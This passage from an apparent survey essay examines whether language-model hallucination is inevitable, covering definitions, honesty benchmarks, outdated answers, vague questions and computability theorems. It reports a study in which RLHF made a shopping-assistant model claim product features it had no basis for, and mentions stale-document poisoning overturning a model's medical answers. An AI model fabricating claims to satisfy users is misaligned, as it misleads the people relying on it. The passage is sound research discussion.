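They argue that the limit proved by Ziwei Xu and colleagues doesn't apply to this goal, because the output has to match the model's internal state rather than the outside world. That seems correct. For short answers such as dates, a program could query a model many times, count the contradictions and add a suitable hedge, and its score would not depend on the choice of f.

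But a faithful model can still make confident errors. If it answers "yes" to the question about the Great Wall ten times out of ten, its confidence is 1, so an unhedged "yes" is perfectly faithful. Yona and colleagues think that only adding knowledge can remove such errors, which they call "honest mistakes" but which are still hallucinations by their own definition.

Confident errors are not inevitable either, since a model can hedge every answer that its training examples don't settle. This resembles constant abstention, except that the user gets a possible answer to check. Yona and colleagues rightly object that hedging every answer equally gives no useful signal. As with abstention, the theorem applies again if we require every state to answer infinitely many unseen prompts without hedging.

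For the five flat answers, the definitions compare as follows:

| Case | Mismatch with f | Inconsistent with training data | False memorization or generalization | Confident error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Repeated falsehood | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Wrong inference | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Failed calculation | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
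| Lucky guess | No | Yes, if unsupported is enough | No | No |

### A behavioral measure of honesty

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, measure whether models acknowledge the limits of their knowledge, without examining the models' internal states. They call this epistemic honesty and note that a model can be "occasionally wrong yet epistemically honest". In their medical example, a model that admits it has no reliable information about a drug interaction is safer than one that invents a dose and reports 80% confidence.

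Their 3,000 questions are ones that a model should be unable, or at least unlikely, to answer from what it has. They concern invented entities, events after the model's training, very obscure facts, and details removed from a supplied document. A program labels each response as an abstention, a hedge, an unqualified correct answer or an unqualified wrong one. The overall score is

EHQ = 0.30 × EHQ₁ + 0.45 × EHQ₂ + 0.25 × EHQ₃,

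where EHQ₁ is the share of responses that abstain or hedge, EHQ₂ is the share that are not unqualified and wrong, and EHQ₃ measures how closely stated confidence matches accuracy among the unqualified answers.

Under the first two terms, an abstention or hedge earns 0.75 points, an unqualified correct answer 0.45 and an unqualified wrong answer nothing. An unqualified lucky guess therefore earns 0.30 points less than an abstention, even though it is true. An unqualified answer based on knowledge of the obscure fact is penalized by the same amount, because the label doesn't record why the answer was right.

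Fourteen models scored between 0.31 (GPT-4o mini) and 0.81 (Claude 5 Sonnet). Poor reading doesn't explain the low scores, because the models answered 99.2% of the questions correctly when Şenol and colleagues put the missing details back into the documents. GPT-5.4-mini answered all 259 correctly, yet its EHQ was 0.41.

The program that assigns the labels agreed only modestly with human judgments on a sample of 560 responses, and it missed many cases of restraint. It underrated the Claude models less than the others, which gave them an advantage, but they also took the top four places when humans assigned the labels.

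A model that always abstained would score perfectly on EHQ₁ and EHQ₂ in every formal world, so the theorem doesn't make this kind of dishonesty inevitable. The model would have no EHQ₃ and therefore no overall score, because it would give no answers whose confidence one could check.

### Indifference to truth

The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater think "hallucination" is the wrong word for false output from a chatbot. They argue that ChatGPT produces bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech without regard for whether it is true. This differs from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. They consider even a language model's correct output bullshit, because developers design the models to produce convincing text.

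On this view, all five cases are bullshit, and so is an ordinary correct answer. Bullshit is then inevitable because of how the models are built. The theorem is irrelevant, since even a model that agreed with f on every string would produce bullshit.

In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) replies that a model can track truth indirectly, as a compass helps us find geographic north by tracking a magnetic field. For example, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true. He adds that indifference to truth isn't bullshit without an ulterior motive, since a person singing a song doesn't care whether the lyrics are true but isn't bullshitting. In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject "bullshit", "hallucination" and "confabulation" because they think none of these metaphors helps us understand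 factual mistakes.

The point about motives is disputable. *The Polite Liar* (2025) locates the indifference in a reward system that favors convincing output whether or not it is accurate, so there can be bullshit without a bullshitter. The compass analogy is more useful here because it lets us measure indifference by how much a model's claims vary with its evidence.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely a model's claims follow its own estimates of what is true. Its Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the probability a model gives to a statement and whether it asserts that statement. The index is near 1 when the model's claims have little to do with its estimates, and near 0 when they follow those estimates closely or, if r is negative, systematically reverse them, which would be lying. This separates false claims that reflect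 a mistaken estimate from false claims made regardless of the estimate.

In one experiment, Llama-3-8b acted as a shopping assistant. The researchers varied what it knew about whether the cheapest of three products had a feature the customer wanted. They compared the model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model toward outputs that people rate highly:

| Information given to the model | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed the feature, after |
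|---|---|---|
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |

The second row is a clear case of fabrication, because the model had no basis for the claim. Liang and colleagues think the training mainly made the model less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about what was true. The model was small and was trained for immediate customer satisfaction, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. But they show that the same model can fabricate rarely or often depending on its training. A claim that all output is equally indifferent to truth can't explain this difference, and neither can a theorem that applies to every model regardless of training.

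### Errors without fabrication

The diagonal construction makes an output false by setting f(s) to a different value, but this can't make the output a fabrication, because whether the model had any basis for its answer depends on the examples it had already seen. If f(s) had been set to match a groundless answer, the answer would have been true but still groundless.

The theorem implies fabrication only if we also assume that the model asserts its answer without grounds. Suppose a model has no information about the capital of Peru. If it outputs "Lima", it fabricates, whether or not f(s) is "Lima". If it outputs "Perhaps Lima, but I'm guessing", it may be wrong, but it hasn't fabricated. Computability doesn't force a model to produce the first output rather than the second. Under the formal definition, admitting the guess doesn't make the second output any less of a hallucination.

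The best reply is that false answers harm people whatever their cause. A patient who takes ten times the right dose suffers the same harm whether the model invented the figure, copied it from a bad website, inferred it from a similar drug or made an arithmetic mistake. This is a good reason to measure overall error rates and to be interested in a theorem about errors, even if "hallucination" is a poor name for them.

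But it doesn't justify treating all mismatches alike, because the harm also depends on what the patient does with the answer. Someone who reads "500 mg, but I'm guessing, so check the label" is more likely to check than someone who reads "500 mg". It also doesn't justify ignoring lucky guesses, because a patient who gets the right dose by luck may trust the model next time, when the guess could be wrong.

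The cause also matters for preventing the harm. Searching a library catalogue would expose the invented book, and a calculator would fix the multiplication, but neither would correct what the model learned about the Great Wall.

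## Answers that change with time

The ground-truth function f does not depend on time, so it gives the prompt "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" a single correct output. The right answer was Rishi Sunak on 1 July 2024 and Keir Starmer on 1 August 2024, so whichever name f returns is wrong on one of those dates.

An acceptable-answer map doesn't solve this, because a set containing both names would still accept "Sunak" in August. In Remark 7 of *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki and colleagues note that we can treat such a map as fixed if we ignore how acceptable outputs change "depending on the era", and they use a fixed map in the rest of their analysis.

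### A truth function with a date

The obvious fix is to give the truth function a second input, the date t, so that f(s, t) is the correct output for prompt s on date t. To allow several acceptable answers, let F(s, t) be the set of outputs acceptable on that date.

A model is frozen if its training has ended and it returns one fixed output h(s) for each prompt s, whatever the date. If, for some prompt s and two dates t₁ and t₂, the sets F(s, t₁) and F(s, t₂) have no member in common, then every frozen model errs on s on at least one of the two dates.

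This holds because the model returns the same string h(s) both times. If h(s) is not in F(s, t₁), the model errs at t₁. If h(s) is in F(s, t₁), it can't also be in F(s, t₂), so the model errs at t₂.

Picking outputs at random from fixed probabilities doesn't help. No string is acceptable on both dates, so the probabilities of an acceptable output on t₁ and on t₂ add up to at most 1, and the two error probabilities add up to at least 1.

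This result requires only one ordinary fact that changed, whereas the inevitability theorem constructs a truth function from the model's outputs. It covers all frozen models at once, even a lookup table or a model with unlimited computing power. But it guarantees only one error, which may fall on a date before the model existed. A model trained in August 2024 that answers "Starmer" is wrong only for July, when nobody could have asked it. The error is harmful when the fact changes while people are still using the model.

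The learner that goes through a list of functions and keeps the first one that fits its examples can also fail when answers change. If the training data pairs the same prompt with "Sunak" in one example and "Starmer" in another, no function of the prompt fits both, and the learner searches forever. Adding the date to each example removes the contradiction.

### Putting the date in the prompt

The proof assumes that the model receives the same string on both dates. If the prompt includes the date, the strings differ and the model can answer each correctly. Formally, s and t together make one longer prompt, and f is an ordinary ground-truth function again. The date is often added without the user's knowledge. According to *Dating the Model* (2026), the default templates of Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS insert the current date above the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation),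 and providers commonly add it too.

However, models don't always use the date. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) asked 67 models which province various old addresses were in. Twenty of the models had learned about the reform, meaning that they gave the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned it. Without a hint in the question, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Starting the question with "as of" and a recent month raised this share to 100% for six models.

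The position of the date also mattered. With today's date in the system prompt and reasoning turned off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. With the date in the question and reasoning turned on, 7 of 8 models never gave only the old province.

Some of the old answers may be defensible, because a question that names an abolished district might be about the old map. Phan and Nguyen think this may explain the behavior of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. It doesn't explain the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which gave the old province for 82% of 120 wards even when the question used only the ward's current name.

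van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found a similar inconsistency. When the system prompt stated a year, models asked for the current year gave the stated one 94.6% of the time. The researchers also had models continue phrases such as "In 2030 there", to find the year at which the next word switched from "was" to "will". Stating a year in the prompt moved the switch to that year only 1.7% of the time. A model can therefore repeat the right date and still write as if it were a different year.

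Even a model that used the date perfectly would not know about unpredictable events after its training. One question in *FutureSim* (2026), a forecasting test, is who will become Nepal's new prime minister. The answer, from March 2026, is Balendra Shah. A model trained in 2024 could infer from the date that the prime minister might have changed, but it could not work out the new one's name.

### How many answers go out of date

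Here is a hypothetical example. Suppose a model was right about every question in some set when its training ended. Each year, 10% of the answers that are still the same change, and none change back. The model is then right about 90% of the questions after one year, 81% after two and 72.9% after three. A model three years out of date is therefore wrong on

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

of the questions. More training data from before the cutoff wouldn't reduce this number.

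A single rate of change is a simplification. If half the answers change at 20% a year and the other half never change, the model is again wrong on 10% after the first year. Later losses are smaller than under a single 10% rate because many of the changeable answers have already changed. After three years, the model is wrong on ½ × (1 − 0.8³) = 24.4%.

Real questions vary far more than this. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts 4,031 questions into 12 classes, from answers likely to change within an hour to answers that should never change. Language models assigned the classes, and human annotators agreed with 76% of them in a sample. For 1,121 of the questions, the rate of change depends on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table, for example, may change daily during the Games and not at all between them. Many answers can also change at once,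 as when the Vietnamese reform merged 52 provinces on the same day.

### Dated answers and abstention

A frozen model can also avoid the error if some output is acceptable on both dates. "On 1 July 2024, the prime minister was Rishi Sunak" is true in both July and August. If F accepts this sentence on both dates, the two sets share a member and the proof no longer applies.

Whether F should accept it in August depends on what the user needs. Someone who wants to write to the prime minister still has to find out who that is, but knows to check. The model also needs a rough idea of how old its information is. This seems achievable, since van Adrichem and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models' estimates of the current year were within a year of when their post-training data ended.

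"I don't know" also avoids a wrong answer on both dates, but it can withhold a correct one. In the hypothetical example, a model that declined every question after three years would avoid the 27.1% of answers that were wrong and withhold the 72.9% that were right. To do better, it would have to judge which answers were likely to have changed.

Models do abstain when they lack information about recent news. For *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, each with the option "Not enough information to answer". Without search, five commercial models, all now old, chose that option for 43% to 77% of the news questions but for at most 0.5% of general-knowledge questions.

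Asking about an event that is absent from a model's training data is an easier test than asking about a fact that has changed since training, because the model has no outdated answer to give. If the prime minister has changed, for example, the model has learned the old answer, and nothing in its training data shows that this answer is out of date.

### Looking the answer up

If a model can search the web, its output depends on what the search returns that day, so the system is no longer frozen. Two recent benchmarks measured how much searching helps. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) used 200 human-checked questions about news from November and December 2025 and allowed up to five searches and five page visits per question. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collected 144 questions about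 fast-changing facts from three existing benchmarks.

| Questions | Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 news | GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% |
| Late 2025 news | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% |
| Late 2025 news | DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% |
| Fast-changing facts | GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Fast-changing facts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
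| Fast-changing facts | Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |

Newer models have replaced all six. The answers to the news questions don't change, so the scores without search reflect missing knowledge rather than outdated knowledge. Some of the correct answers were guesses. For example, when asked which US agency had struck a dock in Venezuela, several models inferred that it was the CIA from the agency's history of covert operations.

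Search helps only if the model searches when it needs to. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BlindToChange*, tested this with people who had recently died or left office. For each person they asked a direct question, such as whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare was alive (he died on 5 March 2026), and an indirect one, such as which veteran British computer scientists could write a foreword for a new book. They kept an indirect question only if the model had recommended the person in all three attempts without search.

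For people who had died, these were the results with each developer's own search tool and high reasoning effort:

| Model | Direct questions correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 69.0% |

When all the models used the same search tool, Claude Opus 4.7 didn't search at all for 23% of the indirect questions about people who had died.

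The impossibility result doesn't apply to the indirect questions. A list of computer scientists without Hoare was acceptable both before and after his death, so the two sets of acceptable answers overlap and even a frozen model could have given a good answer. Errors on these questions are also hard to find by checking claims one at a time, because an answer that recommends Hoare doesn't include the claim that he is alive.

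A search can also return old pages. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers it had previously got right.

Outdated pages seem to mislead models less when current ones appear beside them. When Phan and Nguyen supplied old and new passages together, the five tested models that knew about the reform gave outdated answers at most 5% of the time, while seven small models that didn't know about it did so 14% to 30% of the time. In a test by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of questions correctly from the right documents alone and 64.6% after the researchers added outdated ones. The score fell to 55.6% when they mixed in pages on similar but different questions, many of them newer than the right documents, so trusting the newest page is not a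 safe rule.

### Whether an outdated answer is a hallucination

Bowen Xu argues that induction makes hallucination inevitable under what he calls the Open World assumption, that an intelligent system faces unbounded space, time and tasks. He borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and concludes that it always will be, until one day it is slaughtered. Xu accepts that more data can make errors rare in a closed world, where new cases follow the same pattern as the training data.

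Induction shows only that errors can't be ruled out. A change in the facts can produce an actual error, because a frozen model that gives the old answer without a date is wrong once the answer changes. But Xu attributes such outdated knowledge to environmental change and doesn't count it as hallucination. His example is someone who learned that the capital of China is Chang'an, when it is now Beijing.

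A good reason for his view is that a model that answers "Sunak" in August 2024 is using outdated evidence, unlike one that invents a prime minister with no evidence.

The boundary between environmental change and false generalization is less clear than Xu suggests. He describes environmental change as the case where past regularities no longer apply to the present. That also happens to the turkey, which he uses to argue that false generalization is inevitable. The prime minister example is ambiguous in the same way. If the prompt gives a date after the model's training ended and the model answers "Sunak", it is both relying on outdated knowledge and generalizing from the past to a period it has no information about.

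Benchmarks of time-sensitive questions don't make this exception. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) defines such a question as one with a verifiable factual answer that can change over time. Phan and Nguyen label an answer from before the reform "outdated" and count it as incorrect. For their direct questions, Phukan and colleagues count both the old answer and any answer that expresses uncertainty as wrong. These benchmarks measure accuracy, so they don't contradict Xu, but their error rates include errors that he would not count as hallucinations.

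Answer keys can also go out of date. When Hu and colleagues checked the reference answers behind apparent failures, they found that 76% of the annotation errors were answers that had changed since they were recorded. A model that gave the current answer to one of those questions would have been marked wrong.

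## Contested, vague and unsettled questions

The ground-truth function f has a value for every prompt, including prompts for which people see no single right answer. Such prompts differ in what stands in the way of an answer:

| Kind of question | Example | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | Is an attraction 10 km from the hotel "close"? | "Close" has no agreed cutoff |
| Ambiguous | Did the Bucks' frontcourt do most of the damage? | "Frontcourt" has two meanings |
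| Disputed | Was the government's tax reform fair? | People disagree about values or interpretation |
| Open | Is the continuum hypothesis true? | The usual axioms don't settle it |

Reiter gives the first two as borderline cases of hallucination. The frontcourt example comes from *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023), a study of computer-written basketball reports. Some people take "frontcourt" to mean the center and the two forwards, while others leave out the small forward. Suppose the Bucks scored 100 points, of which the center and power forward scored 45 and the small forward 15. The frontcourt then scored 60% of the points under the first definition and 45% under the second, so the claim that it scored "most" of them is true only under the first.

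Van Deemter had questions like the tax question in mind when he doubted that one can always say what is objectively true in a political essay. The continuum hypothesis states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. If the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) are consistent, they neither prove nor disprove it.

### Whether there is an answer to find

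Suppose f returns "yes" or "no" for every prompt of the form "Is an attraction d meters away close?" If it returns "yes" at 100 meters and "no" at 100 kilometers, then at some distance it must return "yes" and one meter further it must return "no". Most people find such a cutoff absurd, but rejecting it leads to the sorites paradox, because if one meter never makes a difference, an attraction 100 kilometers away is close too.

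Philosophers disagree about how to treat vague terms. Epistemicists such as Timothy Williamson think there is an exact cutoff but we can't know where it is. On this view, the ground-truth function f has a value at 10 km, but nobody could write the training example. Supervaluationists such as Kit Fine think there are many equally good places to draw the line, and that a sentence is true only if it is true wherever we draw it, so f may have no value at 10 km. The continuum hypothesis divides people in a similar way. Some think it has a definite truth value that the axioms fail to capture, and others think there is no fact beyond what the axioms settle.

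The answer to a disputed question can depend on which theory of truth we use. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, contrast several. The correspondence theory counts a statement as true if it matches an objective fact, the coherence theory if it fits a wider system of beliefs, and the consensus theory if a community would agree on it under ideal conditions. They argue that accuracy against a fixed "ground truth" captures at most a narrow, empirical notion of truth. The choice of theory matters for whether a tax reform is fair, but much less for a citation of a nonexistent court case, since none of these theories gives us a good reason to call the citation true.

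### Leaving contested prompts out

The simplest repair is to make the ground-truth function f partial, leaving it undefined on contested prompts so that no output there counts as a hallucination. The diagonal construction requires f to have a value that differs from each model's output on some prompt, but it can use the remaining prompts for this.

Let U be an infinite set of uncontested prompts, and suppose a program can decide which prompts are in it. A program can then list them as u₀, u₁, u₂, …. Let f(u_k) be a string that differs from the outputs of the states at positions 0 to k on u_k, and leave f undefined outside U. The training examples now all come from U, and the state at position k has seen at most those for u₀ to u_{k−1}. That state errs on u_k and every later prompt in the list, so it still makes infinitely many errors.

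"Uncontested" is vague, but U doesn't have to contain every uncontested prompt. If we imagine a museum that stays open forever, prompts of the form "How many people visited the museum on day n?" would be enough. Each has a definite answer that the earlier counts don't determine.

The construction requires that we can choose f freely on U. If U consists of prompts such as "What is 7 + 1?", people agree both that each prompt has an answer and on what that answer is, and a short program gets them all right. Many questions are uncontested because there is an accepted way to answer them. Leaving out contested prompts therefore doesn't refute the theorem, but it doesn't make the constructed f any more like the truth either.

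Leaving out every request for a political essay also excuses too much, because a model could then invent a statistic in one without it counting as a hallucination. It is better to leave out individual claims. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators label subjective opinions and other claims that are neither true nor false "Unevaluable", and can still judge the other claims in the same answer. Van Deemter similarly encourages annotators of advertisements to overlook phrases such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere", because a customer would struggle to prove them false in court.

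### Accepting several answers

An acceptable-answer map could accept both "yes" and "no" to the question of whether the attraction 10 km away is nearby. This seems fair for one answer, but the map is applied to each prompt separately. It could therefore accept "yes" for 10 km and "no" for 9 km, although no cutoff for "nearby" makes both answers right.

We can exclude such combinations by borrowing from supervaluationism. We allow any cutoff between, say, 1 km and 20 km, and count a model's answers as right if some single cutoff makes them all right. A program that always uses 5 km never errs by this standard, so the impossibility result doesn't hold for these questions. The standard also explains how we can detect some errors without knowing the truth. Reiter mentions a medical summary that contains both "no family history of bowel issues" and "father has history of colon cancer", so one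 of the statements must be false.

A ground-truth function f that accepts every side of a political dispute also accepts an essay that presents one side's view as settled. Li and colleagues count this as a type of hallucination, which they call "consensus illusion". A single-valued f is worse, because if it returns one side's view, the one-sided answer is the only correct output and an answer that describes the disagreement is a hallucination.

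### Reporting the disagreement

We could instead accept only answers that report the difficulty. For the continuum hypothesis, Suzuki and colleagues accept the reply that ZFC neither proves nor disproves it. This works well because the reply is a mathematical result. For the frontcourt, "Yes, if you count the small forward" is true whichever meaning the reader has in mind. For distance, "It's 10 km away" is more useful than "close" or "not close".

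Disputes over values are harder to model with a ground-truth function. A report of a dispute is itself a factual claim and can be false, as in "Astronomers disagree about whether the Earth is flat." To judge such reports, someone has to decide how many dissenters, and which ones, make a question disputed, and that decision has borderline cases too.

### A third truth value

Another option is to let claims be true, false or neither. In the best-known version, by the logician Stephen Kleene, "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, false if both are false, and neither otherwise. If "The museum is close" is neither, then so are its negation and "The museum is close or it isn't". Many people would call that last sentence true, as supervaluationists do.

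Adding a third truth value, "neither," also does not remove the sharp cutoff. As the distance grows, "close" changes from true to neither at one exact meter and from neither to false at another, so there are two cutoffs instead of one.

The effect on the theorem depends on what we ask of the model. If it must label each claim "true", "false" or "neither", then f is again a total function with one right answer per claim, and the diagonal construction can always choose a label different from the model's. With only three labels, the construction has to target one state at a time, as with yes-or-no questions. If only false claims count as hallucinations, the model can avoid hallucinating by making claims that are neither true nor false. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) uses a practical rule of this kind, under which a vague or noncommittal answer isn't a hallucination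 unless it contradicts the reference or contains a specific, verifiable falsehood.

### Truth relative to a framework

We can also specify the framework for a question. If "close" means within 5 km, then 10 km isn't close. If we add to ZFC the axiom of constructibility, which roughly limits sets to those we can build in stages from explicit definitions, we can prove the continuum hypothesis. If we add the proper forcing axiom instead, we can refute it. The framework plays the same role as a reference world, and choosing one gives f a value at more prompts.

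This is the best fix for ambiguous words, though it can fail in practice. Thomson and colleagues gave their annotators a glossary, but people who already thought they knew what "frontcourt" meant didn't always check it. The fix often doesn't settle disputed questions, because two people may agree that a tax reform is fair by one standard and unfair by another, and still disagree about which standard to use.

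A framework can also leave questions open, as ZFC does. One might hope a model could at least answer every question its framework settles and abstain on the rest.

### What a program can answer within a theory

The coverage theorem in Imamura's *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* shows that this hope fails for many mathematical theories. Let T be a consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, and which is strong enough to prove the result of any computation that finishes. Examples are the usual axioms of arithmetic and ZFC, assuming each is consistent.

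Suppose M is a program that always halts, answers "yes" to every sentence that T proves, and answers "no" to every sentence that T refutes. On open sentences it may do anything, including abstain. The argument that M can't exist goes as follows:

1. Let S be the set of sentences to which M answers "yes". S contains every provable sentence and no refutable one, so it separates the provable sentences from the refutable ones.
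2. Because M always halts, a program can decide whether a sentence is in S by running M on it.
3. But no program can decide a set that separates the provable sentences from the refutable ones, so there is no such M.

Imamura takes step 3 from work Raymond Smullyan published in 1958. We can prove it with the self-referring program D, which we used to show why some models must abstain. This time, D takes a program's text and gives M a sentence of arithmetic that encodes the claim that the program outputs "no" when given its own text. D always halts when given its own text, so T proves what it outputs. If M answers "yes", D outputs "yes" and T refutes the sentence. If M answers "no" or abstains, D outputs "no" and T proves the sentence.

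M therefore answers wrongly or abstains on some sentence that T settles. The argument doesn't depend on whether open sentences are true. We could leave them out, accept any answer to them, or give them a third truth value, and the result would be the same. So even if we don't require a model to answer the continuum hypothesis, it can't correctly answer everything that ZFC settles.

The theorem also limits how well a model can report that a question is open, because no program can reply "neither proved nor disproved" in exactly the right cases. Suppose a program could always tell whether T leaves a sentence open. Whenever it found that a sentence was settled, we could search through all possible proofs and would always find a proof or a refutation. The program and the search together would perform the same task as M, which is impossible.

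The requirement that M always halts is essential, because the proof search described earlier answers every settled question correctly if it may run forever on the open ones. Imamura shows that for some harder pairs of sets, no procedure can do this, even if it may run forever on the open questions.

By contrast, Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, settles every sentence in its language. For example, it settles whether every whole number is either y + y or y + y + 1 for some y. The slow algorithm mentioned earlier finds the answers, so there are no open questions and no limit on coverage. Open questions and a limit on coverage both appear when we add multiplication with its usual axioms. Imamura notes that the existence of an algorithm doesn't show whether a deployed language model will answer correctly.

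### Who decides when experts disagree

Outside mathematics there is usually no proof to consult, so the people who label a benchmark choose the values of f. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, studied how well such people agree. They split chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases into sections. Annotators, who included medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers, judged whether each section contained a factual error. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers then reviewed 834 sections, nearly all of which had conflicting labels from the annotators or from GPT-5.

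Some sections had two or more judges of the same kind:

| Judges | Both found an error | Both found no error | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotators | 2% | 82% | 16% |
| Medical experts | 79% | 2% | 19% |
| Fact-checkers | 58% | 9% | 33% |

The first annotators look consistent mostly because they rarely marked anything. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.15. The medical experts and fact-checkers agreed with each other on only 73% of the sections. In 12% of their judgments, the medical experts indicated that they needed to do more research.

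The evaluation of GPT-5 as an error detector depended heavily on who judged the errors. When Cecil and Freedman used only labels on which the first annotators were unanimous, 2% of the errors GPT-5 reported counted as real. When they added the medical experts' decisions, 90% did. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because GPT-5 had helped choose which sections the experts reviewed.

The reviewed sections were the difficult ones, and many of the first annotators' labels were oversights. Cecil and Freedman can't separate real disagreement from carelessness, so these numbers don't show that a third of medical facts are in dispute.

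An evaluation can record disagreement between judges instead of settling on one answer. Schmidtová and colleagues had 19 to 22 usable judgments for each hotel description in one of their datasets. They used the percentage of judges who saw a hallucination instead of a majority verdict. This replaces the two values of f with a scale from 0 to 100%. But a score of 40% could mean that a word is vague, that it has two meanings, or that 60% of the judges missed an obvious error.

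A defender of f can reply that most factual questions aren't contested, and there is evidence for this. Thomson and colleagues had four people recheck 796 errors from their basketball reports. All four confirmed the error in 88% of cases, and they split evenly in only 1.6%. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, three sets of labels agreed on 94% of 50 claims. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting hallucinations, two annotators reached a kappa between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of 17 models. (Kappa is another measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1.)

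Some of this agreement came from how the studies were set up. A majority of earlier annotators had already marked each basketball error, so that sample favored agreement, just as the medical sample favored disagreement. The annotators in *Halluscoring 2026* worked from verified answers, and those who rechecked the 50 claims saw the passage behind the original verdict. High agreement in these conditions shows that people can tell whether an output matches a given answer, but it is weaker evidence that they would have chosen the same answer themselves.

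Still, the reply seems right about the cases that cause most complaints. Opposing lawyers disagree about what a precedent means, but they can look up whether it exists.

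## Theorems that model truth differently

The inevitability theorem requires someone to choose the ground truth after seeing the model's outputs. Other theorems assume a randomly chosen ground truth, or allow any fixed division of outputs into right and wrong. Some of them also give an error rate, which the inevitability theorem does not.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, start with a large finite set of "factoids", plausible pieces of information that no rule can predict. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. The facts are the factoids that have some chance of appearing in the documents the training data comes from, and the rest are hallucinations. The training data contains only facts, at most one per document. The model writes without a prompt, and its hallucination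 rate is the probability that it produces a false factoid. Many documents can express the same factoid, so a paraphrase of a fact isn't an error, although it would be under Definition 4.

Their theorem is about calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Their definition for language models groups factoids by the probability the model gives them. The model is calibrated if each group appears as often in the model's text as in natural text.

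The argument has three steps:

1. The share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next document contains a new fact. (This is the Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing.)
2. A calibrated model must therefore give roughly that much probability to factoids it hasn't seen.
3. Nothing in the training data distinguishes unseen facts from unseen falsehoods, and there are far more falsehoods, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

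Let M be the share in step 1, n the number of training documents, and eˢ the minimum number of false factoids per fact. With probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

Suppose a million training documents include 200,000 facts that appear only once, false factoids outnumber facts by a million to one, and δ = 0.01. The last two terms are then 0.0003 and about 0.006, so a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate at least 19% of the time. If a model's miscalibration is 0.2 or more, the bound is negative and places no limit on its hallucination rate.

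The theorem also assumes that, after training, all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. Without the frequency assumption, the third term is n times as large. In the example, it would be 300 instead of 0.0003, which would make the bound useless. *Innovation* (2026) notes that this weaker bound becomes vacuous once the training set is too large relative to the number of unseen factoids.

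For facts like Wilkins's lunch, this is a much more realistic model of truth than an arbitrary f, because such facts aren't chosen to contradict a language model. Defining facts by what might appear in the data is less realistic, since a truth that nobody would ever write down then counts as a hallucination. But Kalai and Vempala point out that they could specify the facts separately and get the same results.

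However, the theorem doesn't explain invented citations. Books and articles usually appear in many places, such as reference lists and their authors' web pages, so few should appear only once. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical need to invent them and suggest other causes, such as limited model capacity. The same presumably goes for well-known court cases. Kalai and Vempala also see no clear statistical reason for unfaithful summaries, because one can check a summary against its source and discard it if it fails.

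They warn that their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because training after the first stage can reduce it by making the model less calibrated.

### Valid outputs and errors

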